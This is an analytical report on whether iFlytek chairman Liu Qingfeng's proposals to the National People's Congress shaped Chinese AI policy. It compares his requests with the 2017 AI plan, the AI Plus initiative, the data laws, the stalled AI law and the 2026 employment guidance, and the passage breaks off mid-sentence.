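# Did Liu Qingfeng's proposals to the National People's Congress influence Chinese AI policy?

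## What has Liu Qingfeng proposed, and what can an NPC deputy's proposal do?

Liu Qingfeng is the chairman of iFlytek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, and a deputy to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature. The NPC's nearly 3,000 deputies meet in full session each March. Between sessions, a smaller body, the NPC Standing Committee, passes most of the country's laws. The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body that does not make laws, meets at the same time as the NPC, and together the two meetings are called the "two sessions".

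Liu has used the annual session to ask for action on AI, and several of his requests resemble later government policy. In March 2017 he asked for a national "AI+" strategy. Four months later the State Council, China's central government, issued a national AI development plan, and in 2024 the government announced an "AI Plus" initiative. Showing that Liu influenced these policies would require evidence that the body that made them used his proposals. Where such evidence might be found depends on what happens to a proposal after a deputy files it.

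Liu founded iFlytek in 1999 as a second-year PhD student, according to a profile in China Daily (2018). The company began with software that recognises and produces speech, and now also builds large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), lists customers including schools, hospitals, courts, city governments, state-owned enterprises, banks, carmakers and families who buy its learning tablets. The company's revenue in 2025 was 27.1 billion yuan. Liu is its "actual controller", a term in Chinese securities rules for the person who effectively directs a company.

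China Daily's *NPC deputies from Hefei high-tech zone present ideas* (2023) credits Liu with five consecutive terms and 21 years as a deputy. Terms last five years, and a new one began in March 2023. If that was Liu's fifth, the first began in March 2003, and the figure of 21 years is right only if it counts both 2003 and 2023. Five completed terms would put the start in 1998, before iFlytek existed.

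### How a suggestion is handled

Deputies can submit written requests in two forms. A suggestion (建议) needs only one sponsor and can go to almost any party or state body, most often an agency of the State Council. A motion (议案) asks the NPC itself to act and needs the support of a whole delegation or at least 30 deputies. NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024) explains the difference at length, but calls motions "bills". For the same 226 motions in 2026, Xinhua's *Lawmakers submit 226 proposals to annual legislative session* (2026) uses "proposals" and China Daily's *Motions prioritize emerging industries* (2026) uses "motions". The word "proposal" in a news story therefore doesn't show whether a deputy submitted a suggestion or a motion.

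Suggestions are far more numerous. Deputies submitted 8,406 at the 2026 session, a little under three per deputy, according to the latest official count in Xinhua's *8,406 suggestions from lawmakers assigned for handling* (2026). They submitted 9,160 in 2025.

The process starts before the session opens. Kong (2026), in *How are deputies’ suggestions handled?*, describes it from the inside, as deputy director of the Deputies Affairs Commission, the Standing Committee office that coordinates the work. The commission regularly briefs deputies on what government bodies are doing and gives them reference material, so that they can write better-informed suggestions. This is sensible administration, but it complicates any claim of influence, since a well-briefed deputy may ask for something that a ministry is already preparing. (The commission itself dates from 2023, so Kong's account is a guide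 to current practice and not necessarily to that of 2017.)

After the session, officials sort the suggestions by subject and assign each one to a relevant body. At a meeting on 26 March 2025, they divided 9,160 suggestions among 211 organisations. In 2026 there were 206 organisations. The receiving body should talk to the deputy while it works on the suggestion, and it must reply within three months of the assignment, or within six if the suggestion is wide-ranging or difficult. A dissatisfied deputy can object, and under the rules of procedure of the National People's Congress (2021), the Standing Committee's office then sends the matter back to the same body, or to one above it, for a new answer.

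The Council of Chairpersons, which leads the Standing Committee, can choose a few key suggestions on matters of wide public concern, and the NPC's special committees then supervise the work on them. Deputies can also file suggestions between sessions through the Standing Committee.

The body that receives a deputy's suggestion must study and answer it, but does not have to do what the deputy asked. Xinhua reports that the responsible bodies handled and answered all 9,160 suggestions from 2025, a figure that counts replies. Xinhua also says the suggestions helped to improve "a series of policy measures", but does not say how many did so or which ones.

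Local governments sometimes grade their replies, which gives a rough idea of the range of outcomes. Deputies to the county congress in Mengcheng, Anhui province, made 143 suggestions in 2024. Mengcheng County government's *关于蒙城县十八届人大三次会议代表建议办理情况的报告* (2024) puts 108 of them in class A (settled) and 31 in class B (work continuing), and lists four that the county could not yet resolve. It also records a satisfaction rate of 100%, which must include the deputies who made those four suggestions. The national Deputies Law sets no such scale. A grade of "settled" is a weak sign of influence, because a body can settle a suggestion by pointing to work it had already planned.

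Publication is also limited. The Deputies Law requires a public report on how the responsible bodies handled deputies' suggestions (Wei 2025, *Law on the Delegates to the National People's Congress*, which compares the 2015 and 2025 versions). This requirement does not cover every individual reply or the text of the suggestions. Some ministries post replies on their websites, but an outsider cannot count on finding the reply to a particular suggestion.

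### What happens to a motion

The Presidium, which presides over the NPC session, decides whether to put a deputies' motion on the agenda, and it almost never does. According to NPC Observer, only one deputies' motion in the 45 years before 2024 reached the full NPC at the session where it was filed. That was a 1993 request from the Guangdong delegation about preparations for the handover of Hong Kong. The agenda is practically fixed in advance, and only about half of the motions include a draft of the law they ask for.

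The rest go to the NPC's special committees. Over four to six months, each committee asks the relevant party and government bodies for their views, talks to the sponsors, and reports to the Standing Committee with a recommendation. The motions are not public, but the committee reports are, and they summarise each request and the official response. In 2023, for example, a committee responded to a motion for an AI law by promising to study the main issues and press government agencies to speed up their drafting.

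In a study of 10,072 motions from 1983 to 2015, which NPC Observer draws on, law professor Xing Binwen found that motions could put a subject on the official legislative plans, keep a slow project moving, affect the content of a government draft, or push agencies to enforce an existing law better. The clearest case is from 2007, when the Standing Committee amended the Civil Procedure Law based mainly on a motion from that year, whose lead sponsor was the president of a provincial high court. Nothing similar had happened again by 2024. Suggestions place a weaker obligation on lawmakers. Since 2015, the Standing Committee has had to consider them, along with motions, when it draws up its legislative plans.

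Press reports have described Liu's 2017 and 2024 proposals as motions. *两会中的科大人* (2017), a page about alumni at the two sessions in Zhongguo Keda Bao, the newspaper of the University of Science and Technology of China, uses the label for the 2017 proposals. This is doubtful because Liu asked for such things as a national laboratory, an industry alliance and a recruitment programme, which are mostly work for ministries, whereas about 98% of the motions from 2013 to 2022 proposed legislation. The article mentions neither co-sponsors nor a delegation. For 2024, Ma's *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country* (2024) reports that Liu called for a national plan but does not mention a motion.

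Both texts were most likely suggestions, but this is an inference made without the official filing. It could be checked, because if either had been a motion, a special committee would have had to report on it to the Standing Committee.

### Liu's AI proposals from 2017 to 2026

The texts of Liu's proposals are rarely public, so the record of what he asked for comes mostly from newspapers and is incomplete. The fullest list is in Zhongguo Keda Bao's *两会上的校友代表* (2022), which sets out all eight of that year's proposals and calls them suggestions. They include technical standards for AI teaching devices, depression screening for all school pupils, and mutual recognition of test results between hospitals. Another, on lowering the cost of raising children, has little to do with AI.

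The evidence for other years is thinner. Xu (2019) interviewed Liu as a deputy in *2019年是AI规模化落地元年*, under a headline forecasting that AI would enter large-scale use that year. During the pandemic, Liu turned to public health. China Daily's *Deputy calls for AI-powered system to bolster epidemic prevention capabilities* describes a scheme that included robots to telephone suspected cases. Liu brought eight written proposals to the 2023 session, but China Daily's *NPC deputy calls for more efforts toward China's large language models* (2023) covers only one theme. The entries for the last two years are based on a short summary in China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) and an interview by Zheng and Yang (2026), *AI将成为全民智能助手*.

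| Year | Liu's AI proposals | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A national "AI+" strategy, with nine specific requests | Zhongguo Keda Bao |
| 2018 | No record found | – |
| 2019 | No proposal found, only an interview | Xu |
| 2020 | No record found | – |
| 2021 | An AI system for early warning and control of epidemics | China Daily |
| 2022 | Eight suggestions, mainly on AI in education, health care, elderly care and translation | Zhongguo Keda Bao |
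| 2023 | Faster development of Chinese large language models and their use in industry | China Daily |
| 2024 | A national plan for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task | Ma |
| 2025 | Financial support for Chinese AI chips and for companies that train models on them; priority for such models in purchasing by state-owned enterprises; more use of AI in industry | China Daily |
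| 2026 | AI in basic public health services, with entry rules and data safeguards; a national programme on AI and rare diseases; AI education and training; support for one-person companies | Zheng and Yang |

Liu may have filed proposals in the years left blank, and the entries for other years are probably incomplete. His requests in both 2017 and 2024 included legal rules for AI, and changes in employment prompted his 2026 training proposals.

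### Five tests of influence

With so many requests on so many subjects, some were bound to resemble later policy. Five questions help to separate influence from coincidence.

1. Did the proposal come before the government's own work began? The relevant date is the start of drafting, which can be months or years before a policy appears.
2. Does the policy share details that were peculiar to the proposal? An unusual institution or an odd choice of words is better evidence than a popular slogan. Newspaper summaries tend to drop exactly these details, so the test can be hard to apply.
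3. Did others ask for the same thing? The university newspaper that reported Liu's 2017 request for a national AI laboratory carried the same request, on the same page, from Deng Zhonghan, a chip engineer and fellow deputy.
4. Does an official reply, or someone who drafted the policy, credit the proposal? This is the most direct evidence available. It still needs some discounting, since an official who answers a deputy has every reason to be polite.
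5. Did the proposal's distinctive requests also fail? If the government adopted only what many people wanted and left out what was the deputy's own, a shared climate of opinion explains the result just as well.

Timing alone is weak evidence that a proposal influenced policy. In a hypothetical case, a deputy named Chen, who runs a company making delivery drones, asks in March for a national drone strategy, and the State Council issues one in July. But the transport ministry had set up a drafting group the previous autumn, its officials had consulted drone makers, including Chen's company, in January, and six other deputies made the same request in March. Chen's proposal may have made no difference, and Chen may even have got the idea from the officials who were writing the strategy.

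A long career as a deputy makes coincidences more likely. If Chen files eight requests a year for ten years, and the government would have carried out one in ten of them anyway, about eight of the 80 will be met without any influence from Chen, and those are the ones Chen's company will remember. The July strategy would be much better evidence of influence if it contained an idea that only Chen had put forward, such as a public register of rooftop landing pads, and if the ministry said in its reply where the idea came from.

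## Did his proposals shape the 2017 AI plan or the AI Plus initiative?

The State Council's 2017 AI plan is the national policy that most closely matches Liu's proposals, and it covers nearly all of his recorded requests from that March. However, the government had decided in the summer of 2016 to write the plan, and the official account of its origins credits a group of senior scientists.

### Liu's requests and the text of the plan

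Liu called his March 2017 proposal "On systematically planning and accelerating the 'AI+' national strategy" (关于系统规划、加速布局“人工智能+”国家战略). He predicted that within five to ten years AI would be as common as water and electricity, and that it could enter almost every industry. Zhongguo Keda Bao lists only seven of the proposal's nine requests, so two remain unknown.

One of the seven proposals was for a national AI laboratory. *Executive calls for national lab devoted to speech-based AI* (Fan, 2017) reports that Liu wanted it to work on voice and speech. This was iFlytek's field, in which the company had more than 70% of the Chinese market.

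The table compares the seven known requests with the plan, using the *Full Translation* (2017) by DigiChina, a research project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy.

| Liu's request, March 2017 | Nearest passage in the 2017 AI plan | Match |
|---|---|---|
| A national AI laboratory | Existing state, corporate and engineering laboratories to take up new AI research; a few advanced "innovation bases" | Partial |
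| An industry alliance | Companies, industry bodies, research institutes and universities to form a national AI alliance | Close |
| Standards for AI applications, and test methods | A framework of technical standards, standard test data, a system of test methods and a test platform | Close |
| AI courses and public training | AI courses in primary and secondary schools, AI degrees, lifelong learning and retraining | Close |
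| Social support and a legal system | Study of how education, medical care, insurance and social assistance should adapt; research on liability, privacy and property | Close |
| Research in the humanities, and ethical guidance | Research on AI ethics, and a code of conduct for AI design | Close |
| A plan to recruit talent worldwide | Recruitment of leading scientists and teams from abroad, partly through the existing "Thousand Talents" programme | Close |

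Six of the seven requests have a close counterpart in the plan, but this is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because most items on almost any sensible list of AI requests would appear somewhere in such a long document. The plan sets targets for the size of China's AI industry in 2020, 2025 and 2030, lists eight areas of basic theory and eight key technologies, and has passages on farms, courts, elderly care and the armed forces.

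The plan's wording also overlaps with Liu's. The title of his proposal contains "systematically planning" and "national strategy", and the plan has a passage about raising AI to "the national strategic level with systemic layout". These are stock terms in Chinese planning documents, so the overlap is weak evidence that the drafters had read his proposal.

The laboratory is a better test because it was Liu's most specific request. The plan does not include a new national laboratory for AI in general or for speech, but it names speech recognition, drones and pattern recognition as fields in which China should quickly build world-leading companies. iFlytek was already prominent in speech technology, so officials would hardly have needed an NPC proposal to notice the field.

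### Who started the plan and who wrote it

Liu presented his requests at a news conference on 7 March 2017. Four days later the science minister, Wan Gang, told reporters that his ministry was already writing a plan with scientists, companies and entrepreneurs, and that he expected to release it soon after the two sessions (Wen Hui Bao, 2017).

The decision to write the plan came even earlier. At a briefing the day after the plan's release, Li Meng, a vice-minister of science, said that in July 2016 Xu Kuangdi and other academicians (members of China's national academies of science and engineering) had proposed a major national research programme on AI (transcript in State Council Information Office, 2017). The central leadership quickly accepted the proposal and decided on both a development plan and a major research project. The science ministry, the National Development and Reform Commission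 (NDRC, China's economic planning agency) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted the plan with several hundred experts.

This is an official's tidy account, and it may leave out background lobbying. Still, Li was willing to credit a proposal from outside the government, and he credited the academicians' proposal.

The text of the plan supports his account. The Academy of Engineering had done much of the early research, and by the end of 2016 its work on what it called "AI 2.0" was in print. It defined AI 2.0 as a "new generation" of AI and recommended five directions for research:

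- AI that turns big data into knowledge
- the collective intelligence of large groups working over the internet
- "cross-media" intelligence, which combines text, images, sound and video
- hybrid systems in which people and machines work together
- autonomous systems such as driverless vehicles.

The plan lists the same five subjects first among its basic theories and has "new generation" in its title. Some of these terms are unusual enough to show where the drafters got them. The plan contains no comparably distinctive wording from the record of Liu's proposal.

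Companies had some part in the drafting. Wan mentioned them, and Li said some of the experts came from business. It is unclear whether any of them came from iFlytek. If any did, the company had a more direct way to influence the text than a suggestion to the NPC, and Liu's proposal could have drawn on what his colleagues knew of the draft.

The timing makes Liu's influence more plausible if the comparison starts in 2016 rather than 2017. In March 2016, four months before the academicians wrote to the leadership, he asked the NPC for national AI laboratories and pilot zones, according to Beijing Review's *China Expects Greater AI Support* (2016). The 2017 plan includes local AI trials and national AI industrial parks, which resemble the pilot zones. So his 2016 proposal could have helped persuade the government that AI needed more support.

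But he was one of several people making that case. During the 2016 session, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, and AI was suddenly a popular subject. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu and a member of the CPPCC, asked for a national plan on driverless cars at the same session.

The government was also working on AI policy by itself. In May 2016 the NDRC issued a three-year AI plan. *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, presents it as one of China's earliest national strategies for the industry. The plan included a government platform to support AI innovation and a system of standards, according to *Stratégie nationale en matière d’intelligence artificielle* (2017), a briefing from the French Treasury (DG Trésor). Liu's 2017 request for AI standards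 therefore concerned work already covered by an official plan.

By the 2017 session, others were also promoting AI. The Government Work Report that opened the session was the first to mention it. On 6 March, the day before Liu's news conference, Lei Jun, founder of the phone maker Xiaomi and also an NPC deputy, called for top-down planning and a national AI strategy. The reporter Liu Zheng (2017) wrote in *NPC deputy calls for national strategy to develop AI* that Lei thought such a strategy would benefit many industries. Deng Zhonghan wanted a national AI laboratory, as Liu Qingfeng did, and more state investment in chip design.

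Robin Li and Lei Jun also met senior officials in Beijing around the start of the session to ask for support for AI, according to South China Morning Post's *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan* (2017). If business leaders did help advance the plan, Liu would share the credit with at least Li and Lei.

Officials could still have added a line or two in response to Liu's suggestion. The State Council completed the text on 8 July, four months after his news conference, and the science ministry was a natural body to handle the suggestion. The industry alliance is perhaps the most likely addition, but China already had a Speech Industry Alliance, so officials could easily have thought of one for AI without him. An official reply to Liu, if one is ever found, could show whether his suggestion changed the text.

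### What iFlytek received after the plan

On 15 November 2017 the science ministry chose four companies to build "open innovation platforms", which give other businesses AI tools to use in their own products. It assigned speech to iFlytek, self-driving vehicles to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba and medical imaging to Tencent, according to *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan* by USITO, which represents American technology companies in China.

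The speech platform is not the national laboratory that Liu had requested. The ministry gave the same status to three other companies, each in a field where the company was already working. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018), an essay from the American think tank New America, points out that none of the four projects was new and that officials seemed keen to take credit for them.

iFlytek also gained a place on the ministry's new AI advisory committee. Of its 27 members, five came from industry, as Murphy, in *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, shows. One was Hu Yu, a senior vice-president of iFlytek. Liu himself was not a member. The ministry announced the committee four months after the plan came out, so Hu's seat reveals more about how the government carried out the plan than about who wrote it.

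An industry alliance under the NDRC followed in the autumn of 2017. It had more than 200 member companies, and iFlytek joined its leadership along with Baidu, Huawei and others. The alliance essentially met one of Liu's requests, but New America notes that many Chinese technology sectors have such alliances and that their record is mixed, especially in influencing government policy.

The closest match to the laboratory Liu requested is the state key laboratory for cognitive intelligence (AI that can understand and reason), which iFlytek hosts. "State key laboratory" is a long-established official status that many universities and institutes also hold. The 2017 plan already gave a role to such laboratories, including those run by companies. iFlytek could have obtained the status through the ordinary process, and it is unclear whether Liu's request helped.

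These awards show that the government valued iFlytek as a leading speech company. That could have made officials more willing to listen to Liu, but it also explains the awards even if his proposal had no influence.

### From "Internet Plus" to "AI Plus"

The other parallel is the name. Liu's "AI+" strategy and the government's later "AI Plus" initiative use the same Chinese phrase, 人工智能+.

Liu was early to use the phrase "AI+", but he was adapting a government slogan. The State Council issued its "Internet Plus" plan in July 2015 to spread the internet through the whole economy, and the NDRC's 2016 AI plan came out under the same label. Anyone who wanted similar treatment for AI could have arrived at "AI+" by changing one word. Lei Jun mentioned Internet Plus in 2017 when he made his own case for a national AI strategy.

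The 2017 AI plan did not name a strategy "AI+". The term appears in passages on education, where "AI + X" means training that combines AI with another subject, such as biology or law. If Liu's wording had impressed the drafters, the plan was the obvious place to use it.

The phrase became national policy seven years later, when the Government Work Report of 5 March 2024 announced the AI Plus initiative and more research on big data and AI. By then ChatGPT had appeared and Chinese companies were competing to build large language models, so the government had much more recent reasons to act than a proposal from 2017.

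Liu's 2017 requests also differ from the AI Plus initiative in content. Most of the known requests were about building up the AI industry and what supports it, through a laboratory, an alliance, standards, laws and skilled people. The initiative is mainly about getting other industries to use AI. The two are related, since Liu expected AI to spread to almost every industry, but his requests are closer to the 2017 plan than to the initiative, despite the shared name.

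Chen Changsheng, a deputy head of the group that drafted the 2025 Government Work Report, said that AI Plus would combine China's digital capabilities, manufacturing strength and huge market. China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* summarises his explanation, which covers smart devices, large-scale use of AI, core technology, talent and international cooperation. The summary does not mention Liu or any other NPC deputy. Chen was explaining the policy's purpose, not the history of its name, so the omission is only mild evidence against Liu's influence.

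The initiative has since grown. In August 2025 the State Council issued opinions on how to carry it out in fields from scientific research to public governance. According to Economic Daily's *Balancing AI Innovation and Governance* (2026), the 2026 Government Work Report proposed to "advance and expand" AI Plus and to promote AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user.

The 2026 report also introduced "new forms of the smart economy". The 2017 AI plan already had a whole section on the smart economy, though He Xiaopeng, an NPC deputy who runs the carmaker XPeng, described the concept as first proposed in 2025. Government drafters often reuse phrases from older official documents, and "Internet Plus" gave them a ready model for "AI Plus".

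### The 2024 request for a new national plan

In March 2024, Liu again proposed a national plan, this time for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He told Ma that China had built up technology and research teams after the 2017 plan, but that generative AI had intensified the competition and left the country behind the United States in key respects. The new plan would build on the old one and fill its gaps.

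Global Times' *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (2024), which draws on a document from iFlytek, counts nine measures. China Trade News (2024) gives the fullest description of them. The main requests were:

- five years of dedicated state support for general-purpose models, covering computing power, data and algorithms
- local government bonds to pay for computing centres
- a preference for Chinese models at state-owned enterprises, and a rule that sensitive fields use only models under Chinese control
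- a national platform for high-quality training data
- official tests to help industries choose between models, so that developers could not win customers by gaming the rankings
- research on how large models work, and on their use in science
- support for models in many languages, for use in countries that take part in China's Belt and Road Initiative.

The rest concerned education, training, law and ethics, as in 2017. Some of the measures would have helped iFlytek directly. For example, the proposal would have given leading companies and the operators of national AI open innovation platforms cheap, priority access to the national data, and iFlytek was running one of those platforms.

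The State Council does not appear to have issued an AGI plan by December 2026. Parts of the proposal overlap with the priorities Chen set out for AI Plus in 2025, which included industry-specific models, better use of data, improved computing infrastructure and support for young AI researchers. These aims were widely shared, and some local governments had adopted them before Liu spoke. Guangdong province, for instance, had published 22 measures on AGI in November 2023, aiming to build the largest computing capacity for AI in China.

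Liu's more distinctive requests, for the bonds, cheap access to national data and multilingual models, do not appear in the summary of Chen's priorities. Individual ministries may still have taken up some of them in narrower programmes.

AI Plus cannot have been a response to Liu's 2024 proposal, because the government announced it on the opening day of the same session. Liu told reporters after that day's meeting that the country should carry out the "AI+" action in depth, using the government's phrase to support his own request.

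The 2017 and 2024 cases suggest that the government's timetable mattered more than Liu's requests. When he asked for a national strategy in 2017, officials were already writing one, and a plan appeared within months. In 2024 he asked for a plan that nobody in government was known to be drafting, and none followed. Two cases cannot prove this, and officials may have thought AI Plus already served the same purpose. But in 2025 Liu again asked for state-owned enterprises to give priority to Chinese models, this time specifying models trained on Chinese chips, so he evidently did not think his requests had been fully met.

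## Did his proposals shape the rules on data, AI and jobs?

Liu's proposals have no visible link to China's two main data laws, and the general AI law he asked for has stalled. The case for his influence is stronger on jobs, because he seems to have raised the issue of unemployment caused by AI almost a year before the labour ministry announced a policy on it. But much of that policy's wording comes from an earlier government document.

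### The data laws

In 2021 the NPC Standing Committee passed two laws on data. The Data Security Law covers how organisations handle and transfer data of all kinds, and the Personal Information Protection Law limits what they may do with information about individuals.

| Stage | Data Security Law | Personal Information Protection Law |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the Standing Committee's five-year legislative plan | September 2018 | September 2018 |
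| First reading | June 2020 | October 2020 |
| Second reading | April 2021 | April 2021 |
| Passage | 10 June 2021 | 20 August 2021 |
| In force | 1 September 2021 | 1 November 2021 |

The Standing Committee put both laws in the first class of its 2018 plan, the class for bills it thought ready to debate before its term ended in 2023. A team under the legal scholar Zhou Hanhua had already written an experts' draft of a personal information law in the mid-2000s.

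The last annual session before the plan was in March 2018, so a deputy who helped to put either law on the agenda would have had to ask by then. The Revolutionary Committee of the Chinese Kuomintang, one of China's minor parties, did so at that year's CPPCC meeting, requesting a law on collecting, using and trading personal data, according to Global Times' *Personal data rights key to managing big data* (2018). L&E Global's *China*, a note for employers, records that the NPC received a proposal to speed up a personal information law, apparently at that year's session. At a March session around the same time, the NPC's spokesman, Zhang Yesui, said that people at the two sessions were demanding new laws on personal data, according to Yicai Global, which also reported a call from Zhang Jindong, chairman of the retailer Suning, for better data security and standard rules on data sharing.

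No proposal from Liu on data security or personal information has turned up from 2018 or earlier. But the record for 2017 and 2018 is incomplete, and his 2017 request for a legal system for AI might have covered privacy, though the newspaper summaries don't mention it.

A later proposal could still have changed the details. Lu, a scholar who had advised government offices, pointed out in the essay *Translation* (2020) that the drafting was hard. The two laws dealt with closely related problems, sometimes from different perspectives, so the drafters might have welcomed a detailed suggestion from outside. China Daily reported that in May 2020, a month before the first reading of the Data Security Law, a deputy named Wei warned of growing data abuse and cited the European Union's data protection rules as a foreign example.

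The March 2021 session was even better timed, because it fell between the first and second readings of both laws. But Liu's reported proposal that month was about industry. He wanted to combine AI with fields such as basic software and chip design, so that China would control more of its own supply chain. The same article, in China Trade News (中国贸易报, 2021), describes a proposal on data from the China Association for Promoting Democracy, another minor party. The association wanted stronger protection of personal information, and said companies should own the data they collected only after making it anonymous. It also proposed secure platforms where companies could train algorithms on shared data without seeing it.

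Liu's clearest request on data was for a national platform of training data, in his 2024 proposal. The platform would combine public records, electronic books, audio and video, industry data, and open-source material from the internet. According to China Trade News, he wanted the government and the market to settle the intellectual property questions together, and leading AI companies and laboratories to compete for cheap access. The request aimed to open data to developers, whereas the 2021 laws mainly restrict how organisations handle it. The two aims can coexist, but the request is not evidence that Liu had a part in those laws.

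The government was already working on opening data too. The central leadership issued a general policy on the ownership and trading of data in December 2022, the National Data Administration began work in October 2023, and in January 2024 the administration and other departments published a three-year plan to get more economic value from data. Liu's request for priority access was more specific than these policies, so a later rule would suggest his influence only if it included that request.

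In March 2026 Liu did ask for data protection in one field, telling Zheng and Yang that AI health products should meet strict privacy and security requirements. The Personal Information Protection Law had by then been in force for more than four years and already treated health information as sensitive, so Liu was asking officials to apply an existing principle to a new kind of product.

### The AI law

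Liu has called for AI legislation at least twice, in March 2017 and in March 2024, when he asked the government to speed up the drafting and review of laws on general-purpose AI. The published summaries contain no details of what he wanted the law to say, such as who should pay when an AI system causes harm or which systems should need approval, so no provision in a later draft could be traced to him.

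Like the rest of his 2017 proposal, Liu's request came when officials were already writing that year's AI plan, so it is hard to tell whether it influenced them. The plan set 2025 as the target for a first set of AI laws, regulations and ethical norms. Zhang Yesui said in March 2019 that AI legislation was among the projects the Standing Committee would study.

An AI law first appeared on the State Council's yearly legislative plan in June 2023, nine months before Liu asked for faster work on one. Progress on the law has been uneven since then.

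| Legislative plan | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|
| State Council, June 2023 | A draft AI law, to be prepared for the Standing Committee |
| Standing Committee, September 2023 (five-year plan) | No separate entry for an AI law |
| State Council, May 2024 | A draft AI law again, on the same terms |
| State Council, May 2025 | No named draft, only a general commitment to legislation for the "healthy development" of AI |
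| Standing Committee, May 2025 | AI as a subject for research and drafting, without a date for debate |

The law was still on the State Council's list two months after Liu's 2024 request, but a year later the list no longer named it, which was the opposite of what he had asked for. His request may have had some effect that other pressures outweighed, but there is no sign of one in the plans.

In October 2025, the Standing Committee instead added a short article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. The article commits the state to support research on AI theory and algorithms, build up training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Liu had proposed most of these measures over the years, and the 2017 AI plan also included most of them. The article is too general to settle the questions a full AI law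 would have to cover, such as liability.

The position in 2026 is less clear. In her spring 2026 column *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, the lawyer Barbara Li reports that China's Supreme Court announced a faster legislative process for AI laws during the two sessions. Courts do not pass China's statutes, so the announcement is better evidence of official interest than of progress on a particular bill. The court itself planned to handle more AI cases and issue guidance on matters such as the legality of training data. China does not appear to have passed a general AI law by December 2026.

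One likely reason for the delay is that the government has been regulating AI through narrower rules. Its measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023, and rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025. Liu's requests also became narrower. In 2026 he proposed standards for AI family doctors and health assistants, with requirements for accuracy, continuing quality checks, and clear responsibility for how people use these tools.

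Others made much more detailed cases for a general AI law. The China Association for Promoting Democracy proposed dedicated AI legislation in 2021, and deputies filed a motion for an AI law in 2023. That August, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by Zhou Hui published a model AI law. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law and other scholars published another draft in March 2024, the same month as Liu's second request. Unlike Liu's known requests, these drafts contain whole articles that officials could copy into a government bill, if one appears, and that readers could trace by comparing the texts.

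### AI and jobs

On 23 October 2026 the State Council's General Office published policy guidance on adapting to AI while protecting employment. It contains 18 tasks in six areas, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

In an interview with National Business Daily the day before, *暂不必担忧模型的失控，更迫切的问题就在眼前* (2026), Liu said that within five to ten years 10–20% of people might be enough to produce everything society now needs. He considered this a more urgent problem than losing control of AI models. He said that society first needed a safety net, and that this had been his "number one suggestion" (一号建议) at the 2026 two sessions. The newspaper mentioned the new opinions just after these remarks, which makes the parallel look close, but it did not claim that Liu had influenced them.

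Any proposal Liu made in March 2026 came too late to have started the policy on AI and jobs. The labour ministry had announced at a briefing on 27 January that it was drafting a document on AI's effect on the job market. *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift* (Li Lei, 2026) and Xinhua's *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs* (2026) both reported the announcement. The Government Work Report in March promised measures to promote employment as AI develops. During the session, a senior official said that the government was studying policies to create jobs with AI, according to China Daily's *Market reforms key to tap AI job creation potential, says CPPCC member* (2026).

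The ministry was also using the vocabulary of the October document before Liu spoke. The document's title refers to an "employment-friendly" form of development (就业友好型发展方式). The labour minister, Wang Xiaoping, called for an employment-friendly development model on 21 January, as quoted in Xinhua's *China to step up policy coordination to stabilize employment* (2026). A ministry spokesman used the same Chinese phrase at the briefing six days later, according to a report on the news site Huanqiu. The phrase also appears in the national employment plan for 2026 to 2030.

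Liu's earlier proposal is more promising. Before an annual session, probably the one in March 2025, he suggested that China try out a special insurance scheme for workers at risk of losing their jobs to AI. In *As AI disrupts China jobs, could a dedicated insurance fund protect workers?*, Sun describes him as part of a "chorus" asking for more help for such workers. If the 2025 date is right, he proposed this five months before the State Council's opinions on AI Plus and ten months before the ministry's announcement.

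Liu was not the first to raise the general problem, though. The 2017 AI plan had already called for retraining and for research on how social insurance should adapt. His 2025 request influenced the later policy only if that policy took something from it, and the obvious thing to look for is the insurance scheme.

### What the October opinions include and leave out

Yicai (2026), in *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间*, published the opinions in full, so they can be compared with Liu's ideas from all three occasions. In his March 2026 interview with Zheng and Yang, he recommended AI education from school to adult learning, along with simpler compliance, suitable tax rules, finance and subsidised AI tools for one-person companies. In October he also suggested that the working week might shrink from five days to three and the working day from eight hours to four, so that more people could keep a job. He added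 that society might pay people for things that do not count as work today, such as daily exercise or good singing.

| Liu's idea | Nearest passage in the October 2026 opinions | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Special insurance against unemployment caused by AI | Prompt and full payment of ordinary unemployment insurance | None |
| A social safety net | Wider pension coverage for flexible workers, and a larger trial of injury insurance for people in new forms of employment | Partial |
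| AI education and retraining | AI teaching at every stage of education, courses that combine AI with other subjects, and training for young people, migrant workers and the unemployed | Close |
| Support for one-person companies | Start-up services, and cheaper AI for small businesses and the self-employed | Partial |
| A three-day week and four-hour day | Enforcement of existing rights to rest and leave | None |
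| Pay for activities such as exercise | Nothing similar | None |

The close match on education is weak evidence of Liu's influence. Both he and the General Office wanted to offer AI courses through the national online education platform, but the platform already existed and was an obvious choice. The labour ministry had also announced an AI skills training campaign in January.

The opinions omit Liu's shorter working week, but it does not count as a rejected proposal, because they are dated 16 October and he raised the idea in the interview six days later. Nothing shows that he had included it in his March suggestion. His insurance scheme is a better test of his influence. Officials probably had more than a year to consider it, but they kept to the ordinary system.

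One passage might still reflect his influence. The General Office encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period" (失业缓冲期), in which they would warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale and help them retrain or change jobs. The special insurance Liu proposed would also give workers time to adjust, but it would pay benefits after they lost their jobs, whereas the buffer period depends on voluntary action by employers. If the full text of his insurance proposal contained the phrase "buffer period", that would be the most specific match between any of his proposals and a national policy.

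The source of several other passages is easier to identify. Three points in the August 2025 opinions on AI Plus from the State Council (2025) return in the October 2026 text in nearly the same words:

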